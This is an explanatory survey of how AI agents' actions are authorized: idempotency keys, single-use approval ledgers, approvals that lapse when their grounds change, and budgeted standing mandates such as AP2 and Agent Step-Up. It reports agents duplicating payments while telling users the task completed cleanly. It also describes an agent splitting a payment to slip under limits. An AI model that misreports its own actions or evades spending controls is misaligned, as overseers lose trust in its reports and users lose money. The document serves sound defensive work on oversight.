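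Checking first helped little in the harder cases. The same six models caused duplicates in 56 percent of runs where the first request was still on its way, and in 74 percent where the network delivered one request twice. Being able to check could even lead to more duplicates. When leading models used services without keys, they duplicated 28 to 31 percent of the actions they could look up but only 13 percent of those they couldn't, because they usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check.

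Li then changed the services so that every action accepted a key. The agents attached one in 98 percent of runs without other prompting, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. This is strong evidence for putting protection in the service instead of waiting for more careful agents. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report wouldn't have alerted anyone to the extra payment.

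### Nine controls on the same workflows

Xu and colleagues also compared nine arrangements on 282 matched workflows. Each workflow tested four failures: an unauthorized first action, a change to the arguments after approval, a fresh token for a decision already used, and a second use of the same token. The arrangements included three published systems that check authority. Progent applies programmable privilege rules, PACT tracks where each argument came from, and AIRGuard checks authority at the time of the action. The table gives the share of workflows in which each failure got through.

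| Control | Unauthorized first action | Changed arguments | Fresh token, same decision | Same token again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use counting only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 11% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SUDP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
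| Authority check and CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server Ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rows for authority checking alone and use counting alone are the most informative, because each fails where the other succeeds. A system therefore has to check whether an action is allowed and record how often it has allowed it. The zeros for CapLease are less surprising, since a ledger that refuses duplicate records will refuse them in a test. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard do badly in the last two columns because they are designed to check authority, not to count uses.

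Yu and colleagues require a new signature for every grant, so the custodian can't produce a second one from an old confirmation. The 100 percent figure for SUDP therefore reflects how Xu and colleagues set up their test. The gap could still occur in practice, because SUDP allows the approver to be another agent, which might sign a repeated request automatically. A person might also sign again because she thinks the first transfer failed.

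### Why an ordinary ledger did as well

Xu and colleagues built Server Ledger, the system in the last row, for comparison. It keeps the same records as CapLease and moves slots through the same states. But its executor receives only a reference to the record, rather than the full manifest as in CapLease, and has the server check each operation.

The two designs did equally well. For each of the 282 actions, Xu and colleagues tested eight simultaneous attempts to use one approval, a replay of the confirmation, delegation through two levels, and 50 races between revocation and preparation. They found no failures in either design. They also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. No used approval became valid again, and no extra use began. There were also no duplicate effects, as long as the receiving service honoured the key.

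A system could pass such tests by refusing everything, so the evaluation also included budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses. Every legitimate use went through. The full sequence of steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, so speed is no reason to omit the sequence.

The tie shows that the protection comes from the ledger and its indivisible steps, and that the manifest adds none. A company needs a database that rejects a second record of the same decision, not a new kind of token, and it has to make every issuer and executor use that database. The manifest may still be convenient when separate components need to read what an approval permits.

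Sharing one ledger is a restriction. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that CapLease has no theorem for budgets divided among agents when a network failure separates them. The ledger must also never revert to an earlier state. If engineers restored Monday's backup on Wednesday, approvals used up on Tuesday could be used again. Xu and colleagues treat such a rollback as a failure of a trusted component, which CapLease's guarantees do not cover.

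The ledger should also tell an agent why it refused a request. Of 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely finished 9 when they received a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason to make a new plan.

### What happens when the trusted information is wrong

CapLease assumes that four inputs are correct: the description of each tool, the origin of each piece of information, the company's policy, and the rules that decide which calls are equivalent. Xu and colleagues tested the equivalence rules separately on 648 pairs. To measure how much CapLease depends on the other three inputs, they introduced one error at a time into 9,584 security cases.

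| Trusted information | Unsafe actions that went through |
|---|---|
| All correct | 0 |
| A tool that changes things labelled as read-only | 9,302 (97.1%) |
| Outside information labelled as coming from the user | 9,020 (94.1%) |
| The company's policy left out | 141 (1.5%) |

In these cases the failure happens before the ledger counts anything. If a payment tool is wrongly labelled "read-only", the authority check won't stop it, and the ledger can't correct the mistake. Authentication doesn't help either, because it proves only that nobody has altered the label since an engineer wrote it, and the engineer may have got it wrong. The low figure for the missing policy probably means that few of the test cases depended on a company rule, so it's little reassurance to a company whose limits exist only in its policy.

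If the customer's approval page reloads and creates a new confirmation identifier (*e*ᵤ) for the same request, the ledger will treat one decision as two and permit two transfers. CapLease therefore requires every retry of a confirmation request to return the original identifier.

### When the customer wants to pay twice

Sometimes the customer intends the second transfer, for example when she owes the same person two instalments of $500 and *σ* is identical for both. Under CapLease she confirms again, which creates a new *e*ᵤ and so a new authorization with its own key, and the bank treats it as a separate payment. She could also have confirmed a budget of two transfers at the start.

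A system that recognises repeats only by their contents can't make this distinction. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from chosen input fields and, by default, returns the stored result for any match within 24 hours. This works well when an agent files the same support ticket twice. But if the chosen fields were the amount and recipient, a second instalment sent the same day would appear to succeed without any money moving. AWS's guidance reduces the problem by including the workflow's identifier in the digest, though two identical payments within one workflow would still share a key.

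Malcolm Featonby, in Amazon's *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (2021), gives the example of a customer who actually wants two identical servers. Amazon's preferred solution is for the caller to supply an identifier that shows whether a request is new. When the caller is an AI agent, the agent decides whether the customer wants another payment or is still waiting for the first, whereas CapLease leaves that decision to the customer.

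She can decide well only if she knows what happened to the first transfer. If the page asks only whether to send $500, she may agree because she believes the earlier attempt failed, and the ledger will correctly record a new decision and pay again. The page should show any matching transfer that is still in the Prepared state and let her choose between finishing that one and making another.

Some decisions shouldn't be used up. Bindschaedler and colleagues let a system reuse a reviewer's past decision if the policy version is the same, the evidence is equivalent and the reviewer's credentials are still good enough. Each reuse creates a new record that points back to the original. This makes sense when a translator has already approved the same sentence under the same rules, because her judgment is as good the second time. The customer's confirmation should be used up, because she agreed to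 send $500 and a second transfer would cost her another $500.

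## The view that an approval lasts only while its grounds hold

Exact binding and use counting check an action against its approval, but not the reasons for the approval. A third view is that an approval is valid only while the facts, rules and authority behind it stay the same. If any of them changes, the system must get a new decision, even if the action is identical and the approval is unused.

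Bhadane and colleagues set out this view in October 2026, using an insurance claim as their main example. An agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 validly approves one of $4,800. The estimate is then revised to $7,200, so the claim needs a senior reviewer.

### Approval and allowance

Bhadane and colleagues distinguish the approval from what they call an allowance. The approval records that somebody made a decision, and later events can't change it. The agent did approve $4,800 and was entitled to. The allowance is current permission to execute, which a program called the controller issues and withdraws. If a system stores only the approval, anyone who looks up the claim finds the word "approved" and may reasonably pay.

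The claim passes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the payout. The controller checks it against the facts of the case, the policy, the agent's authority, the evidence on file and whether the payment can be reversed.
2. Everything is in order, so the controller records its decision, along with every input it used, and issues an allowance.
3. The revised estimate arrives and the system adds it to the log.
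4. The controller had used the amount in its decision, so it marks that decision as stale and decides again. The new amount needs senior review, so the system holds the payment and sends the claim to a reviewer.
5. When the senior review comes in, the controller checks all the current requirements again, not just the one that failed, before it issues a new allowance.
6. Immediately before paying, the executor asks the controller whether the allowance is still current.

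The executor holds the credentials for the payment system, so the agent can't pay without it.

An approval can depend on its grounds and also have a limited number of uses. *HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between suppliers of AI agents, gives each allowed action a single-use right to be sent. Just before sending, a trusted component rechecks the authority, the approval, which worker now owns the job and whether any holds are unresolved, and only then uses up the right.

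### The read set and the event log

The inputs that the controller records are the decision read set. Each entry names a fact or rule, the value the controller saw and the version that applied. For the claim, the read set might look like this:

| Entry | Value at approval | Event that ends the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | $4,800 | A revised estimate |
| Limit without senior review | $5,000 | A new limit |
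| Agent's authority | May approve claims of this type | A suspension or narrower role |
| Required evidence | Repair quote on file | Withdrawal of the quote |
| Policy version and start date | Version 3, from 1 January | A new version or start date |

A new phone number for the claimant isn't in the read set, so the allowance survives it.

The idea comes from optimistic concurrency control in databases. A transaction reads data without locking it, and the database checks at the end that nobody has changed that data. Bhadane and colleagues apply the same check to business decisions, which may wait for days and depend on earlier approvals and rules as well as data.

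The event log is an ordered list that the system can add to but not remove from. The controller rebuilds the case from the log without calling a language model or looking anything up elsewhere, so the same log and rules always produce the same decision. The log also shows whether anything relevant has happened since a decision. Even the passing of a deadline has to be logged as an event.

Each log entry has a source label, which keeps facts apart from what an agent wrote about them. In the property insurance example, software extracts three exceptions to the guidelines from the application, and the agent summarises them as "one material issue". If the log kept only the summary, nobody could compare it with the exceptions.

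An approval's grounds can also lie outside the case. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order waits in a queue. The system authorized the order under epoch 41, the version number of the agent's permissions at the time. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42, and the executor rejects the order even though nobody has edited the order or the policy. Such evidence might be a market crash, during which a test of the agent in calm trading no longer applies, although the test itself is still valid.

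Shajari's epoch changes only when the agent's overall authority does, so revising the insurance estimate wouldn't change it. The agent could approve claims below $5,000 before the revision and still can afterwards. An optional second number, the authorization-basis version, covers the conditions for a particular action.

Leaving one field out of the check can be enough to cause harm. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, examined a program that runs several coding sessions at once. An approved change to a file waited while another session saved a newer revision. The executor confirmed that the user, file location, operation and permission version were valid, but it did not check the file's revision, so the older change overwrote the newer one. When the revision was added to the check, the executor blocked all 160 conflicting overwrites in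 a controlled test.

### The dispatch theorem and its assumptions

Bhadane and colleagues argue that, given four assumptions, their design guarantees a property they call the dispatch invariant. Under this invariant, the system dispatches a governed action that is irreversible or binds the company to an outsider only if a current decision record permits it.

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
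| Complete interception | Every registered change to official records and every externally binding action goes through the controller, because nothing else has the credentials |
| Authoritative event ingestion | Every relevant event, including an expiry, reaches the log before any later action that depends on it |
| Immutable governance artifacts | Nobody alters the log, the decision records or old versions of the rules, and all of them stay available |
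| Defined dispatch semantics | The final check, the choice of outcome and the dispatch form one step in the same sequence as new log entries |

The proof starts from the fact that the executor can't act without querying the controller. If a relevant event has already happened, it is still in the log, so the controller treats the old decision as stale. No event can enter the log between the controller's response and the dispatch.

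The last part depends on putting the final check and incoming events in a single order, or "serializing" them. Otherwise, the executor could check the allowance, the revised estimate could enter the log, and the executor could then pay using permission that had just ended. With serialization, the estimate comes either before the check, which stops the payment, or after the dispatch, when the payment has already been validly sent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same requirement in its rules for releasing high-risk actions. A system doesn't comply if it rechecks the conditions but lets something change before the action takes effect.

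The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If the revised estimate is still unread in a claims adjuster's inbox, it isn't in the log, so the controller will allow the $4,800 payment. The theorem will still be true, even though the grounds for the approval no longer hold. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this. Their system can establish only that nobody has yet logged a relevant change.

The theorem's guarantee also ends at dispatch. If the bank takes an hour to process the payment and the estimate arrives during that hour, the company has to recover the money. The controller also records an idempotency key, because a lost acknowledgement can still lead to a second payment.

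### Why a restored value doesn't revive an approval

Suppose a clerk enters the $7,200 estimate on the wrong claim at ten o'clock and corrects it at eleven. At noon the claim is back at $4,800 and every value matches the read set, so a system that compared values or digests would pay it.

Bhadane and colleagues' controller refuses because it checks whether a relevant event has occurred since the decision, and the log contains two. They prove that such an event makes a decision permanently stale, though this follows directly from the rule. The better, practical argument for the rule is that somebody may have acted on the higher figure in the meantime, and an estimate that moves twice in an hour should be reviewed again. Keeping a withdrawn allowance withdrawn is also simpler, since two components can't then reach different results about whether it has been restored.

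The delay depends on who has to decide again. The agent can approve the $4,800 claim again almost at once, but a senior underwriter might not be free until Thursday.

Policies can also return to an earlier state. If the insurer lowers its limit to $4,000 and restores the old text a week later, the old digest matches again, and a system that checked only the digest would accept approvals from before the change. Shajari's epoch numbers only increase, so restoring the old authority would still produce a new one. A designer who wants the strict rule needs a counter or log as well as a digest.

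### Putting the policy in the read set

A system can't react to a change of rules unless it has a record that the decision depended on them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?* using GNU Make, a program that redoes a step only when one of the step's listed inputs is newer than its result. The step they tested decided whether a research result had a valid approval. Make handled all four ordinary policy edits correctly when the approval policy was a listed input, and failed on all four when it wasn't.

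In another of their cases, a rule change left the computed number the same but invalidated its approval, which had relied on the earlier policy. A check that only compares numbers would miss this.

Even listing the policy wasn't always enough. When the policy file changed but kept its old timestamp, Make got one of four cases right, while a check of the file's contents got all four right. This is a good reason to store a digest of the policy and not just its date.

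### Effective dates

When a system notices a new policy version, it still has to work out whether that version applies. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling companies' AI agents, treats the time of the decision as an input alongside the policy version, because a company may know of a rule before it takes effect.

An old version of a policy can also still apply after it has been replaced. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a set of business tasks for testing agents, includes outdated documents for this reason, and gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers a past incident. One payment may therefore depend on rules from two dates, which a single "policy version" field can't record. If a storm damages a roof in March and the insurer pays in June, the March terms determine whether the roof is covered, but the June rules presumably determine who may approve the payment.

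The US tax authority sets many tax amounts each autumn for the following year. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, found that applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1 percent on half the returns tested.

### Transition rules and gaps between versions

Lawmakers often write transition rules for existing cases. Bae's main example is a Korean law on small and medium-sized companies. Companies with that status get tax, finance and procurement benefits. A new size test came into force in January 2015, but a clause at the end of the amendment let companies that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. A program that applied only the main text would have reclassified them three years too early.

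Bae wrote the law as a program and compared its results with the status that listed companies had disclosed in 10,901 company-years. Adding that one clause raised agreement from 83–86 percent to 89–90 percent. But the clause can be read as either ending the status of companies that were still too large after March 2018 or giving them three more years. Bae's reading, that they lost the status, matched the disclosures in 130 of the 189 company-years where the two readings gave different results. Even an explicit transition rule may leave people unsure which approvals survive.

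Sometimes no version of the rules covers a case. Suppose version 7 of an insurer's rules applies to claims reported before 1 July, and version 8 to losses that occur on or after 1 July. A claim for a pipe that burst on 28 June, reported on 3 July, falls under neither. Bhadane and colleagues have the controller pause such a claim instead of picking the closer version. Asking a more senior claims reviewer may not help, because the gap is in the rules, and someone with authority over them has to decide which version applies.

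### Honouring old approvals or reviewing them again

Without a transition rule, the system needs a default for approvals still waiting when the policy changes. It can honour them, void them all, or test each one against the new rules.

Honouring old approvals causes the least disruption and is fair to people who have made plans around them, but it can defeat the purpose of a policy change. If an insurer lowers its limit because of a run of fraudulent $4,500 claims, paying the ones already approved would let through the claims that worried it. Bae notes that Korea's Constitutional Court weighs people's reliance on an old rule against the purpose of the new one, which seems a sensible test for a company too.

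Wu and colleagues take the strictest position. Their baseline rules allow a decision to be used only under the exact policy version under which the system made it. If the version has changed, the old decision can't support the action and the system must make a new one, which may still allow the action. A new decision is needed even if someone has shown that the new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't.

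That last rule is less harsh than it sounds, because a policy that permits nothing new may still forbid something the old policy allowed, and that could be the queued action. A policy that only loosens the rules still permits everything the old one did, so a designer could reasonably honour old approvals under it, although Wu and colleagues don't.

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) reports tests in which agents that acted on a remembered copy of the policy broke the current policy in half of the evaluations. When agents reread the policy and then had to pass a version check, the violations stopped, but only 83 of 120 authorized actions got through.

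The third option takes more work to build but usually interrupts people less. When Novak's company adopts version 8 of its payment rules, the system can look up when the company added Brandt Paper as a supplier, find that the requirement for a second approver doesn't apply, and let the payment go ahead. Only payments to newer suppliers need a second approver. This works for rules that software can evaluate, but not for a rule such as "the expense must be reasonable", where Novak's earlier judgment may have depended on the old wording.

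A company can also find out how many approvals a policy change will affect before making it. *VeriWeave Govern* proposes running past cases through a new policy before activating it, and listing those it would newly allow, deny or send for review. A company could do the same with the approvals in its queue. Whoever is changing the policy could then write a suitable transition rule, instead of leaving the choice to the programmer who wrote the version check.

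The company should keep the old rules whatever it decides. *Quipu* (2026) describes a database that stores past versions of both rules and data. After a rule change, a replay of 50 decisions that had satisfied the old rule showed that all 50 were correct when made but would fail under the new rule. An auditor who had only the new rule would have wrongly counted all 50 as mistakes.

### The 42-case replay

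Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a failure and 15 without. Each case is a list of events, such as facts, approvals and proposals by an agent, with an expected outcome. The team ran the cases through their controller and through a simpler one that decides once and never rechecks its decision.

| Result | Decides once | Rechecks after relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
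| Approvals found to have become invalid | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Harmful effects among actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |
| Sound cases held unnecessarily | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The one remaining harmful effect came from an action that was valid at dispatch. The facts changed before the outside system finished, and the company then had to compensate for the effect. Both controllers caught the eight failures that already existed when the agent made its proposal.

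Harmful effects fell from 15 to 1, but requests to people nearly tripled, and the replay doesn't measure whether reviewers would still read them carefully.

These numbers show that the design works as intended, but they are little evidence of how much it would help in a real company. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases, the rules and the expected outcomes, and no live agent took part. The simpler controller never rechecks anything, so it was bound to miss every later change. Two of the four authors give addresses at RunCtrl, a vendor.

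A fairer comparison would be with a system that evaluates the current rules just before payment. The authors concede that such a system could detect many of the same changes, including the increase to $7,200, without keeping a read set. It might not detect the fourth exception in the property insurance case. If the rule requires a senior underwriter's approval, the file contains one, and only a record of what she looked at shows that it covers three exceptions and not four. This is the best argument for storing the grounds of an approval, but nobody has yet compared the two methods.

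### Whole-state and decision-relevant fingerprints

A controller could take a fingerprint, or digest, of the whole case and treat any change as relevant, so that it doesn't have to choose what to watch. Bhadane and colleagues compared this with fingerprinting only the inputs relevant to the decision.

In the 42 cases, the whole-state and decision-relevant fingerprints both detected all 15 outdated approvals. The whole-state fingerprint caused 23 repeat decisions and one unnecessary invalidation, while the decision-relevant one caused 19 repeat decisions. The difference was larger in five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events and no outdated approvals. In these, the whole-state fingerprint caused 74 repeat decisions and five unnecessary invalidations, and the decision-relevant one caused none.

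The second result is almost inevitable, because the authors had declared in advance which events were relevant. It shows that a correct list of events helps, but not how to get one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes the same trade-off for changes to the agent itself. Checking a digest of the agent's entire state detects every change but rejects many harmless ones.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares three checks that a system could make just before acting. It can require that nothing has changed, that nothing the decision read has changed, or that a stated condition is still true. For the $4,800 claim, they would work like this:

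| Change before payment | Whole state | Read set | Condition: loss below $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phone number | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Estimate of $4,900 | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Estimate of $7,200 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

In the sound case that Bhadane and colleagues' controller held unnecessarily, as in the second row, the amount changed but stayed within the same limit. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) argues for the third kind of check, in which a new version makes the system inspect a decision but doesn't automatically void it. The danger is that the stated condition may be only part of the reason for the approval. If a reviewer accepted $4,800 because it matched the garage's quote, "below $5,000" leaves out what she relied on.

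A read set can have the same gap. If an entry is missing, the system acts on an outdated approval and nobody notices, whereas an error in a whole-state check sends somebody an unnecessary request, which they may complain about. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) proposes sending new information to each decision that depends on it, but acknowledges that the information can't reach a decision through an unrecorded dependency. When the dependencies are uncertain, Bhadane and colleagues recommend monitoring more than seems necessary or asking for a review.

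Software can at least automatically record what a program reads, but it can't record everything a person relies on. A reviewer may approve an invoice partly because she remembers seeing the boxes arrive. This view therefore suits automated decisions better than human ones, unless reviewers state their reasons.

### Approvals that lapse on GitHub

Programmers have used approvals of this kind for years. On GitHub, a site for developing software together, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and colleagues review it before it becomes part of the main code. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the site records the set of changes the reviewer approved, called the diff. If a project turns on the relevant option and new commits (saved changes) alter the diff, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until somebody approves again.

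The same lines of code can have a different effect if the code around them changes. GitHub therefore extended the dismissal of approvals to changes in the merge base, the last version that the proposed change and the main code share (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*, 2023). Approvals usually survive if the new base introduces no new changes, so GitHub's rule is closer to a read set than to a whole-state check.

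The 2023 update also made each approval count only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. GitHub had previously combined approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit and had the same destination, so a change could be merged even if no single pull request had enough approvals.

Dismissing every outdated approval is tiresome when a large change needs many reviewers. As a compromise, GitHub lets projects keep old approvals but require someone other than the author of the latest changes to approve those changes. It still recommends dismissal for projects worried about people adding unapproved content to an approved request. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coding agents, limits each approval to one version of the code, one plan and one environment, with no option to keep outdated approvals. Approval for a test system therefore doesn't extend to production.

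Anyone who can dismiss approvals can also delay a release. Since July 2026, projects that use rulesets, GitHub's newer system of rules, have been able to choose which people, teams and apps can dismiss approvals, according to GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026).

### Terraform's outdated plans

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, sets up servers and other computing resources from a written description. It first produces a plan that lists what it would create, change or destroy. A team can save, review and later apply this plan. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows that the saved file includes the configuration, the versions of the add-ons Terraform used and the earlier state of the system.

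Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, even if the plan deletes resources. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that supplying the plan file counts as approval. Terraform's check for stale plans therefore matters a great deal.

A contributor called apparentlymart explains in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* that each snapshot of Terraform's state has a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to, and a serial number that goes up with each new snapshot. A saved plan stores both, and Terraform applies the plan only if both match the latest snapshot exactly. The lineage therefore works as an instance field and the serial number as a freshness field.

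The check covers the whole state, so a change to one server will void a plan that concerns another. The person who started the thread, kansberry, had hoped that only a change in content would make a plan stale, and complained of getting the error without one. But when an operation can delete a database, having to make an unnecessary new plan is a minor inconvenience. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, the company's hosted version automatically discards an outdated plan and may also discard one that nobody confirms within a few weeks.

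The serial number also limits most plans to a single use, because applying a plan that changes something creates a new snapshot. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user tried to reread a plan while Terraform was applying it and got an error that the plan was already stale. A plan that changes nothing can be reused because it creates no new snapshot, but repeating it does no harm.

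However, Terraform's state is only a record of the servers, and somebody can change a server without going through Terraform. If an engineer deletes one by hand, the serial number stays the same until Terraform updates its record. A saved plan can then pass the check even though the server it would modify no longer exists.

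## The view that people should approve limits in advance

Rechecking approvals whenever their grounds change sends people more requests. A fourth view holds that reviewers don't have enough attention to handle them, so a person should give a standing approval, which covers several future actions within stated limits. Under this view, the system should return to the person only when an action falls outside those limits.

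Suppose Novak's company buys from Brandt Paper two or three times a month, always for 200 to 300 euros, and she has never refused an invoice. She could spend ten minutes deciding how much the agent may pay this supplier, and then see only the unusual invoices.

The case for approving limits in advance starts with fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so she may well approve a dangerous one too, even though the system looks safer because she sees more of what the agent does. Software doesn't tire, so it compares the three-hundredth payment with a limit approved in advance exactly as it compared the first.

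The drawback is that the approver agrees to actions nobody has proposed yet. If Novak misjudges a standing approval, the company can lose everything the limits allow, whereas a mistake in approving one exact payment loses only that payment.

### The limits a standing approval needs

Novak might let the agent pay Brandt Paper up to 300 euros at a time, at most four times and 1,000 euros in total, until the end of April. Each limit rules out something the others would let through:

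- *Recipient.* The approval names the account ending 8830. Otherwise the agent could spend the money anywhere.
- *Amount per use.* Without it, the agent could pay all 1,000 euros at once, which no ordinary paper order would cost.
- *Total amount.* Four payments of 300 euros would come to 1,200.
- *Number of uses.* Without it, a faulty agent could make a thousand payments of one euro. For actions that have no price, such as sending emails, this is the main limit on quantity.
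- *Tool.* Permission to make a bank transfer shouldn't extend to setting up a direct debit.
- *Session.* Another job, or another agent, shouldn't be able to use what Novak allowed for this one.
- *Expiry.* If the company changes supplier in May, the unused part of the approval should already have lapsed.

Limiting an approval to one session works well for a task that takes an afternoon, but an approval meant to last a month will outlive most sessions. A designer can instead tie the longer approval to a particular agent, for example by naming a cryptographic key that only that agent holds.

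The most the company could lose under these limits is the smaller of the total and the amount per use multiplied by the number of uses. Here the total is smaller, at 1,000 euros. Novak should decide whether she could accept that loss, because a broken agent might not keep to the usual invoice of 250 euros.

A separate budget for each recipient doesn't limit the total. If an agent may spend $200 with each approved supplier, adding a supplier lets it spend another $200, even though nobody has raised the limit per supplier. The payment product Dakota therefore requires an overall limit, on money or on the number of payments, whenever a customer adds a payee. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

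### How small payments exceed a 200 dollar budget

Suppose a user gives an agent $200 for office supplies, and the agent makes five purchases. The table compares an executor that checks each payment against $200 with one that also records what the agent has already spent.

| Purchase | Amount | Checks the amount alone | Total if this purchase goes ahead | Checks the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner | $60 | Allow | $60 | Allow |
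| Folders | $45 | Allow | $105 | Allow |
| Desk lamp | $70 | Allow | $175 | Allow |
| Headset | $50 | Allow | $225 | Refuse |
| Pens | $25 | Allow | $200 | Allow |

The first executor lets the agent spend $250, although no single purchase comes close to the limit. The second rejects the headset, leaves the recorded total at $175, and then allows the pens, which use up the rest of the budget.

The second executor allows a payment of *a* only if *s* + *a* ≤ *B*, where *s* is the amount already spent and *B* is the budget. It then replaces *s* with *s* + *a*. As with counting uses, the comparison and the update must happen in one step.

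A rate limit can catch some of the same problems. By default, the Agent Step-Up gateway requires a new approval once a user's agents reach five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting read-only actions. A standing approval cannot meet this requirement. In simulated runs by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that split a large payment into small ones succeeded every time without this limit and never with it.

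But an agent that spent $190 every 15 minutes would stay under the limit and still spend $760 in an hour, so the budget needs its own running total.

### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for purchases by AI agents. It began at Google, which has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Version 0.2 came out alongside the donation. According to the FIDO Alliance, its main addition is support for purchases made while the user is absent. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing a standard from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard.

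A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what an agent may do. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each can be closed or open. A closed mandate is tied to one finished purchase. AP2 defines an open mandate as one that contains limits but isn't yet bound to a particular action.

If the user is present, she sees the finished purchase and approves the closed mandates herself, which is much like exact binding. If she is going to be away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides for standing limits:

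1. The user asks the agent to buy, say, a certain pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent drafts open mandates with suitable limits.
2. A trusted surface, meaning a screen controlled by ordinary code and not by a language model, shows her the limits. If she agrees, it signs the mandates, which include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them.
3. The price drops. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the goods and the price.
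4. The agent writes closed mandates for this purchase, signs them with its own key, and attaches the open ones.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the user's card or other payment details, checks the payment against her limits. The merchant checks the goods.

A merchant who isn't sure that the basket matches what the user wanted can insist that she come back and approve it directly.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits on payees, payment instruments, the range for a single amount, the total budget, the frequency and number of payments, and the dates. An open payment mandate can also contain a digest of its checkout mandate, so that money set aside for shoes can't pay for something else. The mandate in the published example names one merchant, limits each payment to $200 and expires after an hour, but it sets no total budget.

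When a mandate does have a budget, AP2 requires whoever evaluates the budget to add each approved amount to the running total described above. The rule doesn't name the company that keeps the total. Kodathala and colleagues tested AP2's reference software and found that the budget was cumulative only if the company using the software stored past payments and supplied them at each check. If it didn't, the signed mandate itself held up, but two payments that were each below the budget both passed even when their sum exceeded it.

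The rule on the number of payments also needs to be more precise. It allows a payment if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". A maximum of 12 therefore allows 12 payments if that count includes the payment under review, but 13 if it includes only earlier payments.

AP2 also has to stop an agent from using one open mandate for two purchases at once. The agent must not present the mandate again until it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker, so it requires the agent's developer to protect these receipts from the model and suggests that ordinary code inspect each closed mandate before signing it.

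That is sensible, but it leaves the agent's own software mainly responsible. AP2 allows payment companies to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. A credential provider that kept its own register could refuse the second purchase even if the agent's software failed.

Read literally, the ban on reuse would also prevent a second monthly payment after the first succeeds, even though the frequency limit exists to permit it. And the rule for checking goods doesn't allow an agent to spread one open checkout mandate over several purchases. Version 0.2 therefore seems better suited to a single purchase made while the user is absent than to a monthly allowance.

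Because open mandates can remain valid for some time, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. It also advises developers to let users manage their active mandates and to notify users even of purchases the agent makes on its own.

### Bounded grants in Agent Step-Up

In Agent Step-Up, a standing approval, which Kodathala and colleagues call a grant, starts from an action the user has just seen. If Novak approves one payment to Brandt Paper and ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds the standing approval from that payment. Every argument keeps its approved value except the amount, which can vary up to a cap, and free text, such as the message on a transfer, which can vary up to a certain length. Recipients, accounts, file locations and web addresses can never vary.

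The two designs have most of their limits in common:

| Limit | AP2 open payment mandate | Agent Step-Up grant |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One payee or a list | The recipient of the approved action |
| Amount per use | A range | A cap |
| Total | A budget | A cap |
| Number of uses | An optional maximum, with a set frequency | A cap |
| Who may use it | The agent that holds the key | One session, with one tool |
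| Expiry | Optional, but recommended | Always |

Starting from a real action helps because Novak has at least one example of what she is allowing, whereas in AP2 she may have to imagine the purchase. But the later payments copy the recipient of the first, so if she overlooks a wrong account number when approving the first payment, she has approved it for all of them.

Kodathala and colleagues proved in the formal model of Agent Step-Up that no payment under a grant exceeds the amount the person approved, and that the number of uses never exceeds the cap. The proof about amounts needs the same three assumptions as before, but the proof about uses needs none of them.

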